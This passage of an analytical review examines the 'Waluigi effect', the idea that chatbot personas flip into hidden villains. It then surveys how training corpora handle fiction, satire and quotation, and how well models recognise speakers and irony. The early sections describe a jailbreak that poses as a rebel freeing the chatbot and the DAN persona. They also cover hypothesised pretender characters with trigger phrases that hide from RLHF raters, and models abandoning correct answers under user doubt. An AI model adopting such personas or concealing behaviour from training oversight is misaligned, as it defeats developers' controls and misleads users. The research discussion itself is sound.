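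Nardo was right that one bad act moves the weights much further than one good act does, but bad acts are rare enough to cancel this out. In the example, the first turn raises the pretenders' weight from 5% to 100% with probability 0.1%, and otherwise lowers it to about 4.9%, so the average is still 5%. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. The average also stays at 5% if sincere characters sometimes slip, so that a bad reply no longer proves the character is a pretender. In that case, a standard result about martingales implies that the pretenders' weight can reach 50% in at most a tenth of conversations.

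### Whether forgetting rescues the conjecture

Nardo (2023) replied in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* that the oldest turns of a long conversation drop out of a real model's window. The reply used a toy model with friendly and unfriendly tokens. An unfriendly character who pretends to be friendly writes mostly friendly tokens, but once an unfriendly token is in the window, the character writes only unfriendly ones. Evidence of good behaviour drops out of the window as fast as new evidence arrives, so the probability that the character is a pretender stops falling. Once a pretender is exposed, each new token adds fresh evidence of unfriendliness, so every conversation in the toy model eventually turns unfriendly and stays that way.

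How soon a conversation flips depends heavily on the length of the window. With the numbers in the table and a window of 50 turns, the pretenders' weight would settle at 1.9%, and half of all conversations would have flipped after about 1,800 turns. With a window of 200 turns, it would take about 35,000 turns for half to flip.

Commenters on *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* had other doubts. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, questioned whether users often overflow the window, since GPT-4 could already read about 32,000 tokens. Another commenter answered that models recall less of a long text even when all of it fits, which has a similar effect. A third pointed out that a chatbot can keep its developer's opening instructions in the window while it drops later text. If only sincere characters could follow those instructions, the flip would never happen. Tomek Korbak objected that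 models give every token some probability, so a pretender can always switch back. Nardo also conceded that a model that runs for a very long time is more likely to get stuck repeating a phrase such as "the dog and the dog" than to get stuck as a flipped character.

### What could break the bound

The bound assumes that nothing outside the mixture changes the weights, but users can change them a great deal. Suppose a user sends a message that people are 20 times as likely to address to a secret rebel as to a loyal assistant. The pretenders' weight rises from 5% to about 51% before the model writes anything. Nardo recommended this method for jailbreaking (getting a chatbot to break its developer's rules), with the user posing as a member of the rebellion who has come to free the chatbot. The LessWrong wiki also notes that the person typing the prompts often wants the reversal and encourages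 it.

Users can also get a model to change its answer just by doubting it. *Are You Sure?* (2023) reports 67,640 trials in which a simulated user challenged answers from ten models of the time. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17%. The trials covered tasks such as legal and scientific questions, not values. A model that gives way may be playing a timid assistant rather than a villain who had been pretending to be good, but the result shows how strongly a user's next message could affect what those models wrote.

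A model's own errors could also flip a conversation. The bound assumes that bad replies come from bad characters, at the rate the weights imply. But a network might produce a hostile-looking reply through a miscalculation, then process that reply as proof that the speaker is a pretender. If this happened in 0.5% of turns, such errors alone would flip about 22% of conversations by turn 50, even if pretenders had no weight at the start.

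Training can change the starting weights, as in Marks and colleagues' account of emergent misalignment. Nardo argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fails to remove pretenders because they behave well while human raters are watching. Nardo also thought RLHF might make chatbots worse.

One commenter illustrated this with a model that gives equal weight to a sincere character, an open villain and a pretender. Training removes the open villain, so the other two rise from a third to a half each, and the pretender is no more likely relative to the sincere character than before. Another commenter objected that a pretender who sometimes reveals himself during training gets low ratings for it, so he loses weight too. The pretenders most likely to survive would be those waiting for a cue that never came up in training, and Nardo suggested that each remaining pretender has his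 own trigger phrase. Nobody in the discussion showed that such characters exist in a trained model.

### Whether flipped characters turn back

Readers disputed Nardo's claim that characters do not recover. One used the rebellion story to get ChatGPT to explain how to hotwire a car, but ChatGPT refused the next forbidden request. Another pointed to conversations in which Bing's chatbot went back to being a fairly normal assistant. A third had ChatGPT continue a story about a machine called VAUNT. In the continuations, VAUNT often took over the world by force and then, about half the time, became benevolent. Fiction also has stock plots in which villains reform or turn out to have been good all along.

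Nardo answered that a character who starts refusing again may have gone back to pretending to be well-behaved. This is possible, but it makes the claim very hard to test, because no transcript could show that a character had recovered if good behaviour after a flip never counts as evidence of it.

A different criticism concerns where the pretenders' starting weight comes from. One commenter argued that early models were trained on few conversations with helpful AI assistants, so they relied on patterns from human stories. A model trained on many transcripts in which the assistant stays helpful could learn that these form a separate genre with its own rules. The pretenders' starting weight would then be low, however many novels with hidden villains were in the training data.

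### What counts as the opposite

Most characters have several possible opposites. The opposite of a strict judge could be a lenient judge, a corrupt judge or a burglar. An assistant that always answers in English has no obvious opposite. The opposite of something bad also isn't always good. When readers suggested training a model to be evil and then flipping it, a commenter replied that the opposite of a machine that maximizes the number of paperclips might be one that minimizes it, which sounds about as dangerous.

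The best-known example of a flip changed ChatGPT's persona but hardly inverted its values. In early 2023, many users asked ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a persona that ignored its developer's rules. Nardo called DAN the perfect Waluigi to ChatGPT, but another reader noted that DAN was still friendly and informative, and differed from ChatGPT mainly in having fewer restrictions.

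The premise about description length has a related problem, because the length depends on what the model has already learned. Nardo accepted that the relevant measure is −log₂ P(character), where P is the probability the model gives to that character. A model trained on most of the web has already learned what "unkind" means, so describing a kind character first may not shorten the description of an unkind one. Even where it does, this shows only how few words a user would need to ask for the villain, not how often the villain appears unasked. For this reason, one commenter thought the claim about elicitation was backwards, arguing that training ChatGPT to be nice made mean replies harder to get and that people noticed them more because they had become rare.

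### A version that multiplies probabilities

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, derive a Waluigi effect from a different formula. Instead of adding up the characters' weighted probabilities, they multiply the probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

Here o is a possible output, Pᵢ(o) is the probability that character i produces it, and the weights β add up to 1. Suppose the kind character gains weight, no character on its side loses any, and the model's overall output stays very close to what it was. Lee and colleagues prove that at least one character opposed to the kind one must then gain weight too.

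For example, when the only possible outputs are a kind reply and a hostile one, the formula averages the characters' log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of a kind reply and the chance of a hostile one). Suppose these are +2 for a kind character, 0 for a neutral one and −2 for a hostile one, with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The average is 0.8. If the kind character's weight rises to 0.6 and the average has to stay at 0.8, the hostile character's weight must double to 0.2.

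The result depends on the requirement that the output barely changes. Without it, the kind character could take its extra weight from the neutral one, and the model would become kinder, with the average rising to 1.0. Lee and colleagues justify the requirement partly by noting that developers often penalise large departures from the original model during fine-tuning. But developers fine-tune a model because they want its behaviour to change. And since the theorem assumes that the output stays nearly the same, it cannot by itself explain a flip. At most, it implies that a later prompt could bring out a stronger hostile character.

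Lee and colleagues also prove that, for small changes, bringing out the hostile character and then suppressing it reduces bad outputs more than only reinforcing the kind one. They present all this as a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have identified such characters in any particular model.

### What the argument predicts

If the argument is right, sudden flips should be more common than gradual drift. One revealing reply shifts most of the probability to the new character at once, so a transcript should show an abrupt change followed by steady behaviour in that character, with no slow decline in politeness beforehand. The timing of flips would also help to distinguish between the explanations. In a fixed mixture, the risk of a flip per turn falls as a well-behaved conversation goes on. With forgetting, the risk falls and then levels off above zero. If the model misreads its own errors,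 the risk could stay constant from the start. If users are responsible, flips should cluster after particular kinds of message.

The argument also predicts that a character will turn into its opposite more often than it will change in other ways. For example, a polite assistant should become a rude rebel more often than an equally polite pirate. To test this fairly, researchers would have to decide what counts as the opposite before looking at the results. They would also have to measure how often the rebel appears when nobody has first described a polite assistant. One commenter proposed a blind comparison of models before and after fine-tuning, with Nardo's predictions registered in advance.

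Finally, removing stories about hidden villains from the training corpus should make flips rarer, and adding stories of redemption should make recoveries more common. Several readers asked whether removing fiction would solve the problem, and one replied that real life contains treachery too. Nardo's pink elephants suggest the same, so removing only novels could leave much of the effect in place. An easier test is to start with a villain and see how often it turns good. Readers listed several fictional villains who do, including Gru from *Despicable Me*. But if such stories are rarer than stories of hidden evil, characters introduced as villains should turn good less often than characters introduced as good turn bad.

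## What surveys of training corpora show about fiction, quotation and satire

The effect of removing novels from a corpus depends partly on how much of the corpus they make up. Researchers have measured the shares of novels, forum threads, opinion pieces and news in several corpora. They sorted texts by genre or format, not by whether the authors meant what they wrote.

### Novels in training corpora

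OpenAI trained its first GPT model on BookCorpus, a collection of self-published ebooks, and Google trained BERT, another early language model, on the same books plus Wikipedia. The creators of BookCorpus had downloaded free English books of at least 20,000 words from the website Smashwords and published only a few summary figures about them. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, examined the original files and found only 7,185 different books among the 11,038 the creators had reported. They also counted the books in each genre folder and found that romance novels made up 26.1% of the collection, fantasy 13.6% and vampire stories 5.4%. There was little nonfiction, so almost every value statement in the first GPT model's training text came from a work of fiction. The books' genres were labelled only in the folder names, which are not part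 of any book's text.

Later developers added books to much larger amounts of web text. Roland and So cite Alex Reisner's count in *The Atlantic* of about 170,000 books in the training data of LLaMA, which Meta released in 2023. About a third were fiction. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) collects published figures that suggest a steep decline in the share of books, from about 15% of The Pile, an open corpus from 2020, to 4.5% of LLaMA's training mixture and 0.2% of Dolma, an open corpus from 2024. Dolma's successor, Dolma 3, has no separate source of books. If LLaMA's fiction titles were about as long as its other books, fiction made up roughly 1.5% of its training text.

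*Common Corpus* (2025) lists about 875 billion tokens of old books and newspapers, mostly out of copyright, including 82 billion from American books and 199 billion from American newspapers. It sorts them by language and by whether they are books or newspapers, so it does not show how many of the books are novels.

### Fiction and argument on the web

Most training text now comes from web pages. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, into 24 formats. They had a large language model assign a format to each of about 80,000 pages, then trained a much smaller classifier on its choices and ran it on the whole corpus. On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the classifier agreed with it 92% of the time overall, but 80% on its worst format.

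Wettig and colleagues also measured how two quality filters change the mixture. Developers use such filters to pick the pages they train on. FineWeb-Edu favours pages that look educational, while DCLM-fasttext favours text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. These are the six formats in which authors seem most likely to state values that are not their own:

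| Format | Share of corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Essays, editorials and other nonfiction writing | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Transcripts of speech | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| All six | 51.2% | 44.0% | 63.8% |

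Creative writing here means short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics. Even a 1.9% share is a lot of text in a large corpus. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a corpus of 24 trillion tokens, uses a copy of these labels as one of its two sets of format labels. If it had the same share of creative writing, about 456 billion of its tokens would be creative writing, or about 1.6 million times the length of *Moby-Dick*.

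Fiction is a small part of the 51%. Journalists quote politicians they may disagree with, bloggers are sarcastic, and commenters repeat claims in order to attack them. So a developer who removed all fiction would leave most of the text where unendorsed values can occur. The 51% includes all text of these kinds, and most of its sentences are probably sincere.

A second classification, in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), divides the English part of HPLT, a multilingual web corpus, by register. Register is the linguist's term for a variety of text used in a type of situation, such as a recipe or a sermon. A classifier trained on hand-labelled web pages put 18.1% of the English data under narrative, 6.5% under discussion, 5.4% under opinion, 0.5% under lyrics and poems, and 0.2% under speech. Another 23.6% received more than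 one label.

None of the nine main registers is fiction. A short story would probably count as narrative, which also includes news and blogs. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 404 billion of the 545 billion narrative tokens in a less heavily filtered version of the corpus are news. The two classifications give similar shares for forum discussion, but their figures for speech differ more than tenfold. The difference in speech may be partly because the HPLT figures put pages with several labels, such as an interview full of opinions, in a separate group.

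### What the categories leave out

Neither classification has a category for stance or gives a figure for how much text is satirical, sarcastic or quoted. Wettig and colleagues' scheme puts essays under nonfiction writing, so *A Modest Proposal* would probably fall into the same category as a sincere editorial on famine relief. The historian's account of the governor could go there too. The columnist's remark about the boathouse would count as either an editorial or a blog post. A separate set of topic labels puts humour under entertainment, along with films, celebrities and nightlife.

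A label for a whole page would also be too coarse. A news article may contain a reporter's neutral prose, a minister's claim and an opponent's mocking repetition of that claim, each with a different stance. Wettig and colleagues assign only the most prominent format to each page. They suggest that others could adapt their method to new categories, and a researcher could use it to label stance by having a model mark passages instead of pages. The accuracy of the results would depend on how well the model recognizes irony. It would probably mistake satire for sincere argument far more often than the reverse, because deadpan satire looks sincere.

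Dialogue is also hard to count. The figures for transcripts include interviews, court hearings and films, but not conversations in novels, which the surveys count as part of the novel. Counting the words inside quotation marks would give a rough figure, but it would also include titles and scare quotes.

These figures all measure how much of each type of text a model trains on, not what the model learns from it. Myntti and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring effects by training a separate small model on each register, using up to 100 billion tokens. The model trained on opinion did better on average than those trained on narrative or news, while narrative was particularly useful for questions about social situations. But the tests covered knowledge and reasoning, so they do not show whether a model trained on opinions adopts them. Roland and So also studied effects by comparing BERT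 models trained with and without novels.

The surveys also cover only corpora that outsiders can inspect. Developers of the leading commercial models generally do not publish lists of their training documents, and Roland and So call it notoriously difficult to work out what such data contain. The models that most people use may have trained on much more or much less fiction than the open corpora contain.

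### How processing removes frames

Turning a web page into a training example can remove the signs that its author does not mean a statement. Take two invented pages as examples. The first, on a university website, contains *A Modest Proposal* under the heading "Eighteenth-century satire", with a short introduction by an editor. The second, on a site for amateur fiction, contains a chapter of the novel about Lord Harrow, with the tag "historical fiction" and comments in which readers call him a monster. The processing steps below come from real corpora, though few developers would apply all of them.

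Developers first extract the main text of each page and discard the menus, banners and other material around it. This step may remove both the heading about satire and the fiction tag. HPLT's developers also set their extraction program to leave out comments, which would remove the readers' opinions of Harrow. Quotation marks and phrases such as "he said" stay because they are part of the main text.

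Some developers then delete individual lines. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, describe the rules behind C4, a widely used corpus made from a 2019 snapshot of the web. Its developers removed every line that had fewer than three words or did not end with a punctuation mark such as a full stop. Titles and bylines rarely end with one, so Swift's essay would lose both. His name is useful evidence, because a model that has trained on other texts about Swift could connect it with satire. (Swift published the essay anonymously in 1729, so his first readers had to manage without it too.)

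The same rules do more damage to plays and interviews. If a stage version of the novel puts each speaker's name on its own line, the filter deletes every name and keeps the longer speeches. Harrow's speech and the reply from the doctor who opposes him would then read like one person's contradictory monologue. Forum threads have a similar problem when usernames are on separate lines.

In emails and on many forums, people mark quoted passages with a ">" at the start of each line. Markdown, a simple system for marking headings, lists and quotations, uses the same symbol. According to Freeburg, the developers of Llama 3 removed all Markdown markers from their web text because they found that the markers harmed performance. Applied literally, that rule would delete the ">" and make the quotation look like part of the reply.

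Newer methods for converting PDF files often keep structural marks, such as heading signs and quotation prefixes. Freeburg divided corpora into stretches of 8,192 tokens and found that 89% of those in C4 contained no such marks, compared with 15% in a part of Dolma 3 made from PDFs. Five pretrained models predicted prose less well when the headings and similar lines before it were deleted, but writing the same headings in a different notation made no difference. A plain line reading "Chapter 20" would therefore probably be as useful to a model as one with a special mark, but C4's rules delete both.

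Deduplication can remove an editor's introduction. To avoid training on many copies of the same page, the developers of HPLT grouped pages with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 and kept one page from each group. This similarity is the number of distinct pieces of text that two pages share, divided by the number that occur in either one. *A Modest Proposal* has about 3,400 words. If one page has the bare essay and another adds an introduction of n words, their similarity is roughly:

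3,400 / (3,400 + n)

A page containing the essay and an introduction of up to 850 words has a similarity of at least 0.8 to a page containing the essay alone. The two pages then count as near-duplicates, and their similarity gives no reason to keep the one with the introduction. A 100,000-word novel could have a commentary of up to 25,000 words and still count as a near-duplicate of the novel alone. HPLT's developers compared only pages from the same crawl, so a famous essay could still enter the corpus several times, with or without its introduction.

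Deduplicating whole pages does not remove quotations inside other documents. If Harrow's speech became popular, it could remain in hundreds of reviews that condemn him and in hundreds of uncritical lists of "powerful quotes". In BookCorpus, which was not deduplicated, Bandy and Vincent found 2,930 books that occurred more than once, six of them five times, often because the same book was in several genre folders. Each speech by a villain in one of those six books would appear five times in the corpus.

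Books in training corpora can also be missing their endings. BookCorpus was meant to include only books of at least 20,000 words, but 655 files were shorter, which suggests that they had been cut off. One copy of the novel *Hopeless* contained only 30% of its text. If a villain's plans succeed until the last chapter, a copy cut off before then leaves their failure out of the training data.

Finally, developers cut the text into sequences of a fixed length. Freeburg calculates that *Moby-Dick* fills 35 sequences of 8,192 tokens, which he gives as the usual length in pretraining. If Harrow's novel were as long, 34 of its 35 sequences would lack the title page. A short text can also be split if developers join documents end to end and cut the result at regular intervals. If a document is no longer than a sequence, the chance that a cut falls inside it is about the document's length divided by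 the sequence's length. Swift's essay has roughly 4,500 tokens, so the chance would be about 55% for sequences of 8,192 tokens and 14% for 32,768. The small models that Wettig and colleagues trained used sequences of 2,048 tokens, which would always split the essay.

Swift's own remedies, such as a tax on absentee landlords, appear only near the end of *A Modest Proposal*, where his narrator dismisses them. A training sequence that stops earlier contains the case for eating children without the proposals Swift seriously supported. The remaining evidence of irony is the absurdity of the plan.

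Processing therefore mostly removes the frames outside a text and keeps those inside it. The historian's quotation should usually keep its frame, because the quotation marks, the governor's name and the deaths are all in the same sentence. Harrow's line keeps its "he said" but may lose the evidence that the book is a novel. The irony of the columnist and Swift is the easiest to lose, because recognizing it depends most on knowing who wrote the text and where it appeared.

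### Filters that remove words people only mention

C4's developers also deleted every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene and offensive words, which included "sex" and "porn". This filter does not distinguish between using a word and mentioning it, so the same word could remove a harasser's post, a court ruling that quotes the post and a medical page about sexual health. The statement "The weak exist to serve the strong" would pass because it contains no listed word. Swift's proposal to eat children in "A Modest Proposal" would not trigger the filter either, but the essay also mentions "bastard children", so a list that included "bastard" would remove all of it.

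Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus with and without this filter. The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but these contained 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for the ones that stayed. Longer documents are more likely to fail because every additional word is another chance of a match. If each word has a probability p of being on the list, independently of the others, the chance that a document of n words passes is:

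(1 − p)ⁿ

A filter that removes any document containing a listed word is much more likely to remove books than short posts. If each word had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being listed, a 400-word post would pass 96% of the time, while an 80,000-word novel would pass about once in 3,000 times. In real text, listed words cluster in certain documents, so more novels would pass than this calculation suggests.

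Dodge and colleagues sampled 100,000 documents that the filter had deleted and grouped them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. In a sample of deleted pages that the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The filter also removed 42% of the documents that were probably in African American English, compared with 6% of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English. They point out that a word's offensiveness depends partly on who says it, as with slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed, and recommend against using word lists to filter web text.

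The deleted court rulings and medical pages also show people mentioning offensive words for a legitimate purpose. A model needs such examples to learn how people discuss abuse without endorsing it. A filter that removes them but keeps politely worded cruelty could make the distinction harder to learn, although Dodge and colleagues did not train models to test this.

A toxicity classifier, which scores a whole passage for abusive content, could in principle take context into account. But if it labelled rebuttals as abuse, as the models that Gligorić and colleagues tested often did, filtering with it would remove both. The study of C4 examined only the word list, so it does not measure how often classifiers make this mistake when used to filter a corpus.

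Several later corpora filter by web address instead of by the words on the page. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes how developers applied a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the address before extracting any text. HPLT's developers used the adult section of the UT1 blocklist, which is mainly used to control internet access in schools, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). They later checked samples of pages in 22 languages and found that for most languages, no more than about 3% were pornographic.

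Filtering by web address keeps a newspaper report that quotes a slur, as long as the newspaper is not on the blocklist. But the adult section of the UT1 blocklist includes several social networks because their users can post adult material, so a developer who applies it also loses all the ordinary arguments on those sites. A score based on words in the address could also exclude a support site for survivors of sexual abuse if the site's name describes its purpose.

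The quality filters that developers now apply to web text can change the mixture more. FineWeb-Edu roughly halves the share of comment sections and doubles the share of essays and other nonfiction. DCLM-fasttext nearly triples the share of creative writing. Wettig and colleagues tested how much of each filter's benefit comes from such shifts by choosing pages at random to match the filter's proportions of formats and topics. This reproduced 84% of the improvement in average test scores for FineWeb-Edu but only 35% for DCLM-fasttext, so more of DCLM-fasttext's benefit depends on which pages it selects within each category. It might, for example, keep stories with an explicit moral more often than deadpan satire. That would not change the share of each format, so measuring it would require comparing the stories the filter keeps with those it rejects.

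## Tests of whether models recognise quotation, irony and speakers when reading

A text usually contains some evidence of whose values it states, even without its banners, tags and usernames. Researchers test whether models can use this evidence by showing them passages and asking whether a writer is making a claim or repeating it, who is speaking, whether a remark is ironic, or what somebody believes. Models now do very well at naming speakers in classic novels, but they do worse when the answer depends on information about the writer that isn't in the passage.

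### Use and mention in online arguments

In 2024, Gligorić and colleagues tested directly whether language models can distinguish use from mention. They took pairs of posts and rebuttals from existing collections, in which each post was hateful or false. Experts had written the replies to hate. Social media users and recruited participants had written the replies to misinformation, much of it about Covid vaccines. The researchers counted each post as use and each reply as mention, and two people who checked a sample of 160 statements found no exceptions.

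The researchers then gave three OpenAI models a definition of use and mention, with examples, and had them classify each statement. The models made these errors:

| Model | Replies to hate taken for use | Hateful posts taken for mention | Replies to misinformation taken for use | False posts taken for mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 18.0% | 14.8% | 34.4% | 40.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.8% | 20.0% | 8.1% | 49.8% |
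| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.4% | 23.4% | 3.9% |

GPT-4 had the lowest average error, but it still misclassified at least a fifth of the rebuttals as examples of what they rebutted. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended toward the opposite error and classified half of the false posts as mentions.

In a second task, the models classified each statement as hateful or not, or as misinformation or not. GPT-4 classed 8.9% of the replies to hate as hateful and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 11.1% and 22.1%. Perspective, a moderation service that many websites used at the time, rated 20% of the replies to hate as toxic. One fake-news classifier labelled 98% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation, so a site that relied on it to remove false posts would have removed nearly every correction too.

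Gligorić and colleagues argue that mistaking mention for use leads models to misclassify replies as harmful. GPT-4 classed 15.8% of replies as harmful when it had mistaken them for use, compared with 4.5% when it had recognised the mention. Most of the evidence comes from misinformation, where the rates were 16.0% and 4.2%. For hate speech they were 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. Some replies may also be harder to read than others, which would produce both errors without one causing the other. And GPT-4 often recognised that a reply was not hateful even after mistaking it for use, since it took 20% of the replies to hate speech for use but called only 8.9% hateful.

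GPT-4 misclassified 12.2% of the replies that defended Jewish people and none of those that defended disabled people. It misclassified polite corrections with words such as "please" and "gene therapy" more often than replies that called something a lie or fake news. Quotation marks are the standard sign of mention, but replies that contained them were misclassified more often. Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 classed 25% of those with quotation marks as misinformation, compared with 9.8% of the rest. The researchers attribute this to people using exact quotation to distance themselves from especially severe language. The hate-speech results show the same pattern but, judging by the percentages, only seven of about 90 replies had quotation marks.

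Explaining the distinction in the prompt greatly reduced GPT-4's false positives. The best prompt told the model that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, gave worked examples, and had it reason step by step before answering. The share of replies to hate that GPT-4 called hateful fell from 8.9% to 1.5%, and the corresponding share for misinformation fell from 10.2% to 4.2%. GPT-4 still detected nearly as much real hate (77.6%, down from 80.0%) and real misinformation (89.6%, down from 92.0%). GPT-3.5 Turbo also improved, but its detection of real misinformation dropped by about 27%.

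### Later tests of related problems

These models are now outdated, and no one seems to have tested models from 2025 or 2026 on the same pairs. The closest later results concern related problems and mostly use models from 2024 or earlier.

HateCheck is a public suite of short test sentences sorted by type, including denunciations that quote a hateful statement. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports how often three models misclassified each type, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. All three did worst on denunciations containing a quotation. Llama-3 got 94% of them wrong, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. Llama-3 missed at most about 8% of any type of real hate, so nearly all its large errors came from flagging harmless text. The error rates on denunciations containing a quotation are far above GPT-4's in the earlier study. These models are weaker than GPT-4,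 and the HateCheck sentences repeat the hateful statement outright, whereas the rebuttals in the earlier study mostly repeated only a short phrase.

Reclaimed slurs are a harder case. When a member of a group uses a slur for that group affectionately, she is using the word rather than mentioning it, and often only her identity shows that her attitude differs from a hostile speaker's. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and four moderation systems on 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled the posts. The systems' overall agreement with these annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the slur against Black people, nearly every score was below zero. One moderation system, WildGuard,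 flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, although its developers designed it for requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

The annotators' question helped them by telling them to suppose that the author belonged to the group, while the models' basic prompt only described the task. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 moved closer to the annotators, but Llama 3 and WildChat moved further away. The definitions changed the models' explanations more consistently than their verdicts, and the models used the new terms without reliably applying the distinction. For example, "reclamatory", a word from the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a post with the slur against Black people was *derogatory*.

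For each slur, the models also had to choose among eight contexts, including quotation, sarcasm and counterspeech. When given the definitions, most did better overall, but WildChat chose the same three contexts whatever the post contained.

Teaching the distinction probably worked better for rebuttals because a rebuttal contains its own disagreement, so a reminder in the prompt can help a model notice words like "is inaccurate" that it had overlooked. A reminder can't tell the model who wrote a post if the post doesn't identify its author.

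### Who is speaking in a novel

Novels usually do identify their speakers, if not always beside the speech. Vishnubhotla, Hammond and Hirst (2022), in *The Project Dialogism Novel Corpus*, had literature students label the speaker of all 35,978 quotations in 22 complete novels. Two students labelled each novel separately and then settled their disagreements. The corpus has three types of quotation, which *Pride and Prejudice* illustrates:

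- Explicit quotations name the speaker, as in "replied Elizabeth". They make up about 33% of the corpus.
- Anaphoric quotations have a pronoun or description, as in "he soon afterwards added". They make up about 29%.
- Implicit quotations, such as a bare "But not before they went to Brighton?", have no such phrase. They make up about 37%.

The two leading systems of the time named the right speaker for 62% and 63% of the quotations. Both exceeded 90% on explicit quotations but stayed below 50% on the other types. They did very well on *Alice in Wonderland*, where most quotations are explicit and Alice speaks 42% of them, but scored only about 40% on Dostoevsky's *The Gambler*. The most common cause of error was failure to track which character a pronoun referred to. In *The Age of Innocence*, a character asks "Your mother?", and the system built from hand-written rules treated this as a question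 addressed to the mother, so it named her as the speaker of the reply.

Language models attribute quotations to speakers much more accurately than older systems. In *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) gave the smallest Llama-3 model long stretches of each chapter with the quotations numbered, and a list of the characters. The model attributed 90.6% of the quotations correctly, compared with 78.5% for an improved version of one of the older systems.

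But the model had probably trained on these famous books, so it could have memorised who says what. To check, the researchers replaced a speaker's name in a passage with one that occurs nowhere in the book, such as Beatrice for Elizabeth. The model would answer "Beatrice" if it used the passage and "Elizabeth" if it relied on memory. Across the novels, accuracy on the main task correlated with how often the model used the passage (0.52) but hardly at all with how often it relied on memory (0.09).

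The researchers also labelled a novel published after the model's training data ended. The small model scored 97.9% on it, and a larger Llama-3 made three errors in 1,442 quotations. Memory of the novel cannot explain these scores. They are weaker evidence of how well the models handle difficult books, because the older system scored 98.5% on the same novel.

In *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Attali and Epure (2026) reached 94.5% accuracy on the original 22 novels with a much smaller network trained only for this task. The network processes about 2,000 tokens at a time and assigns speakers to all the quotations in them together. Its accuracy was 99.3% on explicit quotations, 95.5% on anaphoric ones and 89.3% on implicit ones.

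The rise from 63% to 94.5% somewhat overstates the progress, because the later test supplies a correct list of characters and leaves out those who appear least. On passages from other books, without such a list, the new model scored 77.5 on a different measure, compared with 68.1 for the standard tool. The remaining errors occur mainly in long conversations among several people, with few reminders of who is speaking. For 2% of the quotations, the software that finds names and pronouns had identified no reference to the speaker in the 2,000 tokens. The tests cover only classic novels in English, so accuracy may differ for amateur fiction or for scripts from which a filter has deleted the speaker names.

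A character's words can help identify the speaker when names are missing. In *Distinguishing Fictional Voices*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) found that most characters in the corpus have distinct voices, and that models which capture both subject matter and style separate them best. But models that captured only meaning seemed to do better at assigning individual quotations to characters, and results varied between novels. Lord Harrow's speeches might therefore still be recognisable by their subject if no other character talks about the weak and the strong.

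A model that names Harrow as the speaker may still not know what the novelist thinks of him. None of these tests measures whether it does, although a reader who can't identify the speaker has little chance of working out the novelist's view.

### Irony and satire

The columnist who praised the cut in sick pay is the only speaker in her text, so identifying the speaker doesn't help a reader detect the irony. The reader has to notice that she cannot mean what she writes.

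Models can recognise irony when a story supplies the facts that reveal it. *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used short stories in which a character makes a remark either sincerely or ironically. In a typical item of this kind, someone calls a meal delicious after the story has said it was burnt. GPT-4 interpreted the remarks better than the human participants did, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse. The comparison with humans makes the result useful, but the stories contain all the knowledge a reader needs, which columns and forum posts seldom do.

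People also find irony harder to judge without context. In *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent*, Wallace, Choe and colleagues (2014) had annotators judge whether Reddit comments were ironic and let them ask to see the surrounding discussion. The annotators regularly needed it, and software of the time also tended to misclassify the comments for which they requested it.

Satire classifiers can also use an article's source as a clue. Researchers often label articles by publication, so everything from a satirical newspaper counts as satire. In *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*, McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019) suspected that classifiers trained on such labels learn to recognise the newspaper instead of the satire. They trained a classifier on German news while penalising it for retaining information about the publication. It became much worse at identifying the publication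 but remained about as good at detecting satire, so the articles contained other signs of satire. Without such a control, a high score could come largely from recognising a publication's style.

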